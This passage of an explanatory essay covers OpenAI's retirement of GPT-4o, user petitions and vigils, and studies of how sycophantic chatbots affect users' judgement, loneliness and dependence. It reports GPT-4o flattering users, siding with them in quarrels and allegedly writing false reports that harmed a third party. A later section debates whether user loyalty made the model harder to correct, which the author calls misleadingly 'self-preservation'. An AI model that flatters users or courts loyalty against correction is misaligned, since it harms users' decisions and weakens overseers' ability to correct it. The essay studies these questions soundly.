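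By mid-November 2026, only the versions in the last two rows were still available. On 14 October, OpenAI gave about three months' notice that it would shut down the two remaining text versions. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it cited neither reason here. It suggests developers move to GPT-6 Luna. Some may be able to keep a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team, though this is unlikely to help someone who just wants to chat.

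In August 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company did "not currently plan to deprecate older models" in the API, and promised advance notice if that changed. The plans changed within about three months, and OpenAI gave the notice it had promised.

Microsoft also sold access to GPT-4o through its cloud service, Azure. According to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, standard deployments of the May and August 2024 versions ended on 31 March 2026, and the end date for other types was 1 October.

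For people who missed GPT-4o's manner, the most important date was 17 February, when chatgpt-4o-latest, the version they had used in ChatGPT, disappeared from the API as well. The dated text versions still available all came from 2024, before the updates of early 2025. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a forum user complained that these versions didn't reproduce the tuning or behaviour of chatgpt-4o-latest. The Hans India reported that fans thought the remaining API model was much worse.

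OpenAI recommended replacing chatgpt-4o-latest with a chat version of GPT-5.1. It shut that model down on 23 July, so developers who followed its advice in February had to switch again five months later.

### Petitions, cancellations and rebuilt versions

Users protested as soon as OpenAI announced the retirement. TechRadar's *‘Time to cancel’* quotes a Reddit user who called for new petitions, writing "We brought 4o back last time," and a paying subscriber who decided it was "time to cancel". Another user, who relied on GPT-4o for writing, emotional support and study, asked for at least an optional legacy mode. Small also reported that some people were cancelling their subscriptions, and others posted screenshots as proof. These reports don't show how many users left or whether OpenAI lost noticeable revenue.

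The largest petition asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o as an option in ChatGPT and the API. It had over 21,000 signatures on 17 February, shortly after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and 23,930 on 11 October. The petition opened in April 2025, before OpenAI first removed the model, so many of the signatures may be unrelated to the February retirement.

On 6 February, while Altman was appearing live on the technology podcast TBPN, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman didn't address the retirement directly. He said that relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concept and were something "we got to worry about more", which gave little encouragement to users who hoped OpenAI would keep the model.

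Some users grieved for GPT-4o. Small repeats a BBC report of a woman in tears over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that many people would be fine, but that others might grieve as they would for a friend because they were losing a support system. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life.

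Quiroz-Gutierrez found other users setting up their own version of GPT-4o through the API, and using the original in ChatGPT to help train it while they still could. In the simplest setup, a program on the user's computer sends each message to OpenAI with standing instructions and perhaps some old conversations, then displays the reply. This avoids ChatGPT's router, but the model still runs on OpenAI's servers, so the rebuilt companion continues to depend on the company.

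A user can get closer to the old manner by fine-tuning a dated version of GPT-4o on saved chats, but OpenAI has been phasing out that option as well. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start, and existing fine-tuned copies will stop working when OpenAI shuts down the version they are based on.

There is little evidence that many users moved to other services. Wu found few Keep4o posts about alternatives. After OpenAI announced a long list of API shutdowns in April, one developer in the *Deprecation notice* thread said he would rather use Mistral, Chinese models or stable open-source ones than fine-tune with OpenAI again. He was objecting to the whole list, which included the first version of GPT-4o.

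### Requests for the weights

The petition of 2 February asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. With the weights, users could run the model without the company. The petition had only 472 signatures in October.

Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier petition that she later updated, had gathered 1,966 signatures. Damore argues that GPT-4o served as assistive technology, especially for neurodivergent people, and that withdrawing it without an equivalent may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. She tells supporters how to complain to the US Department of Justice. Duchesne and Xu's survey found that some people did rely on GPT-4o in this way, but Damore cites no ruling that requires a company to keep selling a product because disabled customers depend on it.

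She also says that 69% of her "relational memory" was erased, citing a drop in the size of her exported ChatGPT data from 1.76 GB on 29 August 2025 to 545.9 MB on 12 September. The smaller export could be missing conversations, but it could also have left out images or other attachments. Both exports date from months before the February retirement, so they can't show what it did to anyone's data.

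Damore's group also planned guides to building local substitutes for GPT-4o, including one with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). She estimates that GPT-4o has 200 to 500 billion. The substitute would be another company's model imitating GPT-4o's style, and with only 7 billion parameters it would probably be much less capable.

In late July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model, including commercially. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI's August 2024 safety document had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings are a reasonable reply to fears that the model would help hackers, but they don't cover sycophancy or emotional reliance, the main concerns in the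 lawsuits. They also predate the requested version by seven months. The coalition may mean the update of late March 2025, known inside OpenAI as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries found was already sycophantic.

If OpenAI wasn't ready to decide, the coalition asked it to at least promise publicly not to delete the model. Anthropic had made a similar commitment for its public models in November 2025. Users couldn't talk to a model in storage, so the promise would meet few of their needs, but it would keep a later release possible and cost OpenAI far less than running GPT-4o.

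When Quiroz-Gutierrez asked OpenAI for comment in February, a spokesperson directed him to the January announcement. By 11 October, OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests for the weights or for a promise to preserve them, according to 量子位. Three days later, OpenAI said it would remove the last two text versions of GPT-4o from the API.

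## Does what users prefer show what is good for them?

All sides in the dispute over GPT-4o appealed to what users preferred, but they didn't always mean the same thing by it. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the April 2025 update. Surge AI asked evaluators which of two models they liked better. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it pointed out how few people still chose the model, and many protesters answered that GPT-4o had improved their lives. These four kinds of evidence can favour different models even when they come from the same person.

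### One user's month

- A rating is a verdict on a single answer, which users usually give within seconds of reading it.
- A choice is what someone picks after trying two or more models.
- Continued use is what she keeps going back to.
- A considered judgement is what she would stand by later, if she knew how things had turned out and how the model had affected her.

Nadia, a hypothetical subscriber, can use either a flattering model or a candid one. She writes that she skipped her brother's birthday because he had forgotten hers. The flattering model says she was right to protect her peace, and she presses thumbs-up. A week later she asks both models whether to cancel a holiday with him. The candid one asks whether she knows why he forgot. She likes the question and uses that model for three days. Then she starts sleeping badly, returns to the flattering model and opens it on 15 of the next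 18 nights.

On 31 March her brother tells her he lost his job the week of her birthday. Nadia rereads the month's conversations and wishes she had taken the candid model's question seriously. She is still glad she had something to talk to at two in the morning.

| Kind of preference | Evidence from Nadia's month | Model it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs-up on 3 March | Flattering |
| Choice | Her pick after comparing the two on 10 March | Candid |
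| Continued use | 15 nights out of 18 | Flattering |
| Considered judgement | Her view after rereading everything | Candid for advice, flattering for company |

Her considered judgement is the best evidence of whether the models did her good, and the only evidence that separates the value of their advice from the value of their companionship. It could still be wrong. If her brother had simply been careless, she might have decided that the flattering model was wise, even though it would have had no more information about him.

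Considered judgements are also hard to collect, because users rarely have the information they need to make them. In HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist who studies sycophancy, said users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". If he is right, someone who says "I know it flatters me, and I like it" might change her mind if she knew about this effect.

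### How flattery affects a quarrel

Jurafsky's remark is based on experiments by Cheng and colleagues, who had earlier found that 11 models often sided with people Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. In one experiment, 804 people each imagined having written one of four posts about a quarrel. The researchers had chosen posts in which readers blamed the writer but GPT-4o did not. Each participant then read an AI answer that either defended the writer or said the writer was at fault.

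In another experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to justify what the participant had done or to condemn it. Afterwards, participants in both experiments rated, among other things, how right they had been and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how the average ratings of people who got flattering answers differed from those of the others.

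| Rating | Someone else's quarrel | Their own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Having been in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

A company that looked only at the last two rows would conclude that the flattering model was better. Participants also trusted it more, and they were as likely to call it objective or fair as people who had talked to the critical model. Many apparently thought they were getting good advice as well as comfort.

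The experiments are less conclusive about harm. In the live chats, the researchers told the critical model to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap in willingness to apologise could therefore exist because flattery made people less willing, because condemnation made them more willing, or both. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for these chats, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a model that pushed them to apologise would have given them worse advice.

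A later study suggests that the comparison model mattered. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattery with neutral answers that gave several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the flattering model did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results can be right, but part of the effect on apologies may well have come from the critical model.

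Cheng and colleagues published their work in *Science* in March 2026 with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. They had also made the delivery of some answers more neutral while keeping the content the same. This "made no difference", co-author Cinoo Lee told reporters, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. What the AI told people about their actions did matter. This suggests that a model could keep the friendliness people liked in GPT-4o and stop taking the user's side by default.

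### What people choose when they can compare

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged the user's views. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with each version, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. They chose the flattering version 54.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% in an even split.

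Participants who chose the flattering version were more likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that it was easy to talk to, but they weren't more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

This result doesn't show that most people want to be flattered. About 227 of the 500 participants picked another version, and everyone had only three rounds on which to base their choice. The researchers gave all three versions the same instructions on tone, but then removed validating and affirming language from the neutral replies, which may have removed kindness along with agreement. Participants therefore had no clear opportunity to choose honest criticism in a friendly voice, which some GPT-4o users said they had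 valued.

To see what happens over time, the same team ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. The researchers assigned some of them to have 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o and gave the rest no chatbot. The conversations were about doubtful decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where easy agreement could do harm.

People with the flattering version felt more understood by it from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. On a seven-point scale, they felt only 0.13 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, compared with a gap of 0.56 for the neutral version. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so the flattering version seems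 to have changed only how people felt about that contact.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and nobody would notice it in a single friendship. The result is still a problem for anyone who treats feeling understood as a benefit in itself. In this trial, feeling understood did not measurably increase people's humility about their own opinions or how understood they felt by other people.

### Liking a model less and wanting it more

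Users' ratings of an AI and their continued use of it can also diverge over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In their study, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

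The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and changed its manner with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. They used the vector to control how much the model sought a relationship with the user, through humour, displays of emotion, personal disclosures and even claims of lived experience. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly, by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

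In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was only about 4 points, because people found the friendly versions slightly less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. They never found the friendly versions more helpful. A company that tested these models in single conversations would have seen an engagement advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained after a month.

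Yet participants grew more attached as the novelty faded. Each week they felt sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. Those versions also made people more eager to seek companionship from AI in future, by about 6 points out of 100. The researchers use the psychological distinction between liking something and wanting it, which usually go together but may not in gambling, for example.

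About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Friendly versions produced about 4 extra cases per 100 people, rising to about 9 per 100 when people also used them to discuss personal matters. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency. That is a strong term, since "wanting" here meant feeling sad when a conversation ended, and people can feel sad to finish a novel even if they enjoyed it less towards the end.

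After four weeks, the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection. This counts against claims that they greatly help or harm the average person.

People in the study liked the version at 0.5 best and rated the friendliest one lower, which is encouraging for OpenAI's attempts to make its models moderately warm. But attachment also peaked at 0.5, so a company can't assume that the degree of warmth people like best is also the safest.

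### Does talking to a chatbot make people less lonely?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of GPT-4o that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran months before the dispute began. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

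On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Neither change is good evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because everyone in the trial used it, leaving no comparison group without a chatbot. The researchers also mention holidays and the seasons as possible causes.

The random assignments are more informative. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Contrary to what critics of a more expressive chatbot might have expected, people assigned the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text, though this difference disappeared with heavy use.

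People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, socialized less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

The participants' use of ChatGPT in the trial doesn't show that they preferred it, either, because each received $100 for completing the study, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper.

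There is better evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. Talking to the companion helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and largely because people felt heard. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness companion app reported better emotional and general well-being than students without it.

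Chatbots compare less favourably with people over a longer period. In one study in the review, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. Many lonely people also don't have someone willing to text with them late at night, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot may be watching YouTube.

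Averages probably hide large differences between users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, describes the same systems intensifying users' existing emotional states, with good results for some and bad ones for others. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Personality, the size of someone's social circle and compulsive use were more closely related to it. Both studies cover only people who had chosen to use companions, and neither can establish cause and effect, but they make it look unlikely that chatbot companionship is good for everyone or bad for everyone.

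### Would the results hold for people who had used GPT-4o for years?

Most people in these trials first used their chatbot at the start of the study. A devoted user of GPT-4o had chosen it herself, perhaps paid to keep it, and might have talked to it every day for a year about the same job, illness or marriage. There is reason to think her experience would differ from theirs.

Part of the difference comes from the kind of problem involved. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery reduced willingness to repair a quarrel by 1.45 points out of 7 when people read about someone else's quarrel, but by only 0.49 when they discussed their own. People know a lot about their own disputes, which may make them harder to sway. But a user who asks for advice on her own marriage has far more to lose from a bad answer than someone reading about a stranger's.

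The chatbots were different too. Ibrahim and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with special instructions and cleared its memory after every conversation. ChatGPT could remember earlier conversations, and some users valued this history as much as the model's manner. But memory may matter less than they believed. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered them, and this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

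A four-week trial with randomly assigned chatbots can't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who chose to use it for a year, because it doesn't include them. They may have benefited more than the average trial participant, since people who found GPT-4o useless or annoying would have left within weeks. Autistic users who relied on its predictable patterns, for instance, needed time to learn them. But a year of use may also have deepened an attachment that no longer did the user any good.

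A better way to study established users is to take the chatbot away from some of them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be 1 point on a test where scores typically varied by 10 points from person to person. The group also met more people face to face. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The effect was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used ChatGPT.

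These people had chosen to use ChatGPT every day, yet on average they were slightly less lonely without it. So continued use doesn't prove that a chatbot is good for someone in every respect. ChatGPT may still have been good for them overall, since most used it mainly for practical tasks, and going without it made no clear difference to their mood or general well-being.

The trial had some limitations. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have said. They also recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who thought of ChatGPT as a partner. The trial ran from May to July 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

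*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who already used companion chatbots. Among those who continued, how intensely they used the chatbots at the first survey had no clear direct link with their well-being at the second. The researchers argue that AI companionship lowers well-being indirectly, by reducing contact with people. Their explanation fits the results of the deactivation trial, but the study is observational, so users may have withdrawn from people before they turned to AI for companionship.

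Nobody seems to have run a trial that randomly assigned long-standing GPT-4o users to keep or lose the model. OpenAI could have run one in the months before it retired GPT-4o, for instance by letting a randomly chosen half of the remaining users keep it longer.

### What OpenAI says it measures

On 4 August 2025, three days before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which explains how it judges success. OpenAI said it cares less about clicks and time spent than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects people to subscribe "for the long haul" if ChatGPT helps them.

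It is sensible to give less weight to how long people spend in ChatGPT. A user who gets a clear explanation of her lab results in two minutes has done better than one who needs an hour, and OpenAI wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. A flat monthly fee also gives a company less reason to prolong conversations than a per-minute charge would.

However, none of these measures would have revealed the problem in Nadia's month. She came for reassurance and got it, returned on most nights, and presumably kept paying. Her return proves little about whether the conversations were good for her, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more eager to return to a model that flattered them, as users of the April 2025 update had been.

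The most promising of the measures is whether a user has done what she came to do, but it depends on how OpenAI defines her purpose. The candle-shop owner wants to know whether her plan is sound. If ChatGPT praises a bad plan, she would probably still say that her question was answered. The mistake becomes clear only when the shop runs out of money, and by then she may be asking ChatGPT about something else.

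OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem. In the same statement, it said it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", but it didn't describe the new measures. It also proposed a test: if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured? This is a good question because a worried sister might notice harm that the user misses and that doesn't show up in the user's ratings. But the answer is an opinion, and different people at OpenAI could judge the same conversation differently.

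A practical way to measure whether an answer helped would be to ask users again later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people get a flattering answer about a quarrel and another 1,000 get a candid one. That day, 800 of the first group and 650 of the second are satisfied. A month later, OpenAI shows them the conversation again, and 450 of the first group still stand by the advice, compared with 600 of the second. A survey like this could detect a difference between satisfaction and benefit that doesn't show up in thumbs-up ratings.

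The survey would miss people who never find out that the advice was bad. Nadia changed her mind only because her brother told her about his job. So OpenAI would also need to ask about outcomes, such as whether the two people were speaking again, and compare the answers across the randomly assigned groups. Many users would find such questions intrusive and decline to answer, so the survey would have to be voluntary, and the respondents might not be typical.

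## Who should decide whether a change in a model's values is an improvement?

Even if a perfect follow-up survey showed exactly how much comfort flattery gives people at night and how many apologies it prevents, somebody would still have to decide how many apologies an evening's comfort is worth. OpenAI makes much the same point in its 2026 essay on the Model Spec, which says that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make between values. The four obvious candidates to make that decision are OpenAI, its users as a group, outside experts and public authorities, and each user for herself.

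### Preferences, interests and values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes several things an AI system could serve, including preferences, interests and values. A person's preferences are what she wants, or would want if she were better informed. Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Values concern what ought to happen, so they also cover what people owe each other.

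The candle-shop owner would prefer praise, but it is in her interest to keep her $40,000. The values at stake include honesty and her right to risk her own money. A model could protect her interests by scaring her off with invented statistics about bankrupt shopkeepers, but that would still be wrong.

Other people's interests count too. In the lawsuit over the false clinical-style reports, GPT-4o allegedly gave the ex-boyfriend exactly what he wanted and harmed the woman he wrote about. We can't explain what went wrong by looking only at what he preferred or what was good for him.

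Gabriel concludes that people will keep disagreeing about values, so the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. On that view, it matters who makes a decision and how, as well as whether the decision is right.

### What Altman said about adult choice

In his post of 10 August 2025 on people's attachment to particular models, Altman appealed to both users' preferences and their interests. He called user freedom a core principle, as quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), but said OpenAI also felt responsible for how it introduces technology with new risks. He wrote that most users can tell reality from role-play, but a small percentage can't. He thought it was fairly clear what to do about a chatbot that encourages delusions, and worried more about subtler cases. For these, he proposed to "treat adult users like adults", which would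 sometimes include pushing back on users "to ensure they are getting what they really want", as quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT*.

Altman's last phrase would allow two different kinds of change. Suppose a woman says she wants to write a novel, and ChatGPT tells her every evening that her first page is brilliant. If it instead pointed out that she hasn't written a second page, it would be holding her to her own goal. But if OpenAI decides that nobody really wants an AI husband and trains the model to refuse the role, it replaces the preferences of users who do want one with its own view of their interests.

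The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 is clearer (OpenAI, 2025). It tells the assistant to say so, briefly and respectfully, if a conversation may conflict with the user's long-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once they understand the concern. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the acceptable reply is "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!" However, the spec also tells the assistant to assume by default that users want to learn, improve themselves and find the truth, which is a mild view about what people ought to want.

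OpenAI's conduct that autumn was harder to reconcile with a single principle. In September it began routing emotional messages away from GPT-4o, even for adults who had chosen it. In October, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that verified adults would soon be able to get erotica from ChatGPT, which Altman again justified as respect for adults. The difference is partly defensible, because someone in acute distress may be less able to choose well than someone looking for erotica, but the routing wasn't limited to people in acute distress.

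### The case for OpenAI

The argument for leaving the decision to the developer runs roughly like this:

1. ChatGPT must have some default manner, and no manner is neutral.
2. OpenAI can see test results, patterns of use and reports of harm that nobody else can see together.
3. OpenAI has to answer for the consequences, in court if necessary.
4. The party that knows most and answers for the result should decide.

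After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI took a similar view. It called user feedback critical but said it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

One objection to letting OpenAI decide is that it earns money when people come back. In April it had more data than anyone, and it still launched the flattering update because users in the A/B test liked it. An honest company can easily make this mistake, since few people question a measure that agrees with the sales figures. The argument for letting OpenAI decide therefore places too much weight on its having the data.

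OpenAI's defenders can reply that it has acted against its short-term interest. The flattering update brought people back more often, but OpenAI withdrew it anyway and then trained GPT-5 to flatter less. The company also says in its Model Spec that it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't help them.

This reply shows that profit doesn't always decide the outcome, but it doesn't help an outsider work out when it has. OpenAI also writes the rules it asks people to judge it by. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and dozens have contributed text, but the people who approve the final version all seem to be staff. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an edition from early 2025, observes that whoever holds the top level of authority can change the other rules. Publishing the rules helps a good deal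 by making such changes visible, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from making them.

The point about data also supports a different conclusion, that OpenAI should show more of it to other people.

### The case for the users

Users know what they use ChatGPT for and what it has done for them, and they bear the loss when it changes. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them this much, users should help decide what counts as an improvement. Lai adds a practical reason, concluding that when people use a model as a companion or build it into their work, how a company makes a change can matter as much as the result.

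The most serious objection to letting users decide is that the model may have shaped their judgment. A man who has heard from GPT-4o every night for a year that he is in the right will probably find a candid model rude. His complaint is sincere, but it partly reflects what GPT-4o led him to expect.

Good teachers also change their pupils' standards, though, and that is no reason to disregard the pupils' opinions of them. A more useful test is whether the influence depends on the person not knowing about it. If the man read the experiments on flattery and quarrels, saw a count of how rarely GPT-4o had disagreed with him, and still preferred it, his judgement would deserve a lot of weight. Some Keep4o supporters might well pass this test, especially those who valued the model's criticism of their writing.

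Disagreement among users is a harder problem. In an invented example, 990 users slightly prefer the new model and would each pay 10 cents a month to keep it, while 10 would each pay $50 a month to keep the old one. The new model would win a vote by 990 to 10, but the old one would win by $500 to $99 if strength of preference were measured by what users would pay. We can't learn which method is fair by asking users again, and counting dollars favours people who have more money.

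### Does loyalty make a model harder to correct?

During the dispute, some people made a stronger argument against relying on users, which VentureBeat described in November 2025:

1. Training on human approval made GPT-4o very good at pleasing people.
2. People who felt pleased and soothed used it more, became loyal and defended it.
3. Their protests made OpenAI reluctant to withdraw it.
4. A model can therefore become harder to correct by pleasing people, even if it has no plan to protect itself.

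Its best-known supporter was roon, the OpenAI employee who had hoped GPT-4o would "die soon". He apologised for the phrasing but stood by the reasoning. He saw the campaign's passion as evidence of what was wrong with the model. A post that Newgas discussed on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, makes the same point more crudely, comparing OpenAI to a cigarette company that cut off its addicts and then gave in.

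This is partly right. OpenAI promised to restore GPT-4o a day after removing it and kept it in ChatGPT for another six months, although it had found in its own tests that the model was more sycophantic than GPT-5. If GPT-4o's fault had been more dangerous, pressure from users to bring it back could have done real damage. The problem may also grow as models improve. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that a sycophantic model uses its intelligence to work out what the user wants to hear, so a more intelligent model should be better at it.

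But users' loyalty to GPT-4o only delayed OpenAI's correction of the model. The company began routing sensitive messages to other models within two months and retired GPT-4o in February.

Popularity is also different from resistance by the model. People campaign for things that do nothing to protect themselves, such as bus routes and cancelled television series. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) mentions people who still resent Apple for turning its laptop logo the other way up more than two decades ago. GPT-4o would have been resisting if it had urged users to sign petitions or behaved better when it detected a test. Researchers could look for the first by raising the retirement in a few hundred varied conversations and counting how often the model encouraged the user to campaign. The argument doesn't depend on such behaviour, so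 VentureBeat's phrase "emergent self-preservation" is misleading, even though the article adds that it isn't meant literally.

A protest against a model's retirement may be only weak evidence that the model flattered users. Suppose a company retires 100 models, half of which flatter users badly, and users protest the loss of 80% of the flattering models and 60% of the others. That makes 40 protests over flattering models and 30 over the others, so learning that users protested raises the probability that a model was flattering from 50% to only 57%. For roon's inference to be strong, people would have to protest only rarely when they lose a good model. The complaints in August 2025 about broken routines and lost choice suggest that people protest such losses quite readily.

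Some of those complaints also exposed mistakes that Altman conceded, including the broken router and the sudden removal of models people relied on for work. Newgas also thought OpenAI had botched the launch, while accepting that many complaints came from the cut in sycophancy. The company has to remain correctable, as does the model. If it treats protest as a symptom of the fault it is fixing, it loses one of the best ways to find out that the fix was wrong.

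### Experts, regulators and courts

Outsiders are attractive judges of whether a change is an improvement. They have no subscriptions to sell and usually no bond with the model. Clinicians can recognise danger that engineers and users miss, and regulators and courts can compel a company to hand over evidence. Keeman and Keeman propose that developers test for psychological safety whenever they replace one model with another, and be open with people about the trade-offs. The first author's company, which runs their scoring tool, might profit from such a rule, but the idea is sound.

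Reaching a verdict from expert measurements still requires a value judgement. In the same study, Keeman and Keeman combine six scores into one, giving crisis detection 30% of the weight and advice safety 20%. GPT-5-mini did better on crisis detection and GPT-4o on advice safety. Readers can recalculate the overall score with different weights for those two measures.

| Weight on crisis detection | Weight on advice safety | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
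|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (as published) | 20% (as published) | 9.07 | 9.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 9.20 | 9.20 |
| 15% | 35% | 9.27 | 9.21 |

These gaps are small, and the published one could easily be due to chance. But the models' ranking depends on how the scores are weighted, and the weighting affects different users differently. In the script about a teenager who self-harms, GPT-5-mini was much safer. In the one about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for advice safety, against 9.68 for GPT-4o. A psychologist who says that missing a crisis is worse than giving a panicking user too much advice is probably right, but deciding how much worse means deciding whom to protect first.

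Courts consider even narrower questions. The judgment in the Raines' case may establish whether ChatGPT was defective and whether the defect caused Adam's death, but it won't establish how warmly ChatGPT should speak to a widower. If companies fear such judgments enough, they may make every answer colder, including answers to people in no danger.

Outsiders can avoid most of these difficulties by setting a minimum standard instead of choosing a personality. For example, they could require a new default model to recognise suicidal intent at least as reliably as the one it replaces. This seems to me the best use of outside judgement, provided the outsiders are independent. The clinicians who rated GPT-5's answers in October 2025 were helping OpenAI, and OpenAI decided which results to publish.

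### Letting each user decide

Many disagreements about tone don't need a common answer. Some people find a tone kind that others find gushing, but software can produce different tones, and a user's choice mostly affects her, so each adult could choose her own.

OpenAI partly does this in the Model Spec. The company says it puts as many rules as possible at the level that users can override most easily, to avoid being paternalistic. In an example from the 2026 essay, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and it counts as a violation if the assistant demands an ethical justification first. Even the rule against sycophancy is a default that a user may explicitly waive.

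Most people never change a default, however, so OpenAI would still be deciding for them. A setting is also of limited use to someone who doesn't know what it does. A user can't tell from the label "More warmth" whether ChatGPT will correct her less often, and she may choose flattery when it would do her the most harm. Some choices also cost money. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that bringing GPT-4o back for $20 a month abandoned many vulnerable users.

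A dissatisfied user also cannot always solve the problem by leaving. Wu draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining in the hope of a change). A long-standing user who leaves gives up most of what she has learned about her model.

Better settings would address some of these concerns. OpenAI could measure how each setting affects ChatGPT's behavior and show the result beside it, for instance, "With warmth on 'more', ChatGPT corrected 70% of users' mistakes in our tests, compared with 80% on 'default'." (The numbers are invented.) It could also let users give instructions in advance, while they are calm, such as "When I'm upset about my sister, don't just take my side." That would respect their choice and protect them from choices they might make in distress. It wouldn't protect the sister or anyone else who is affected but can't change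 the settings, so a minimum standard would still be necessary.

### Six changes and five criteria

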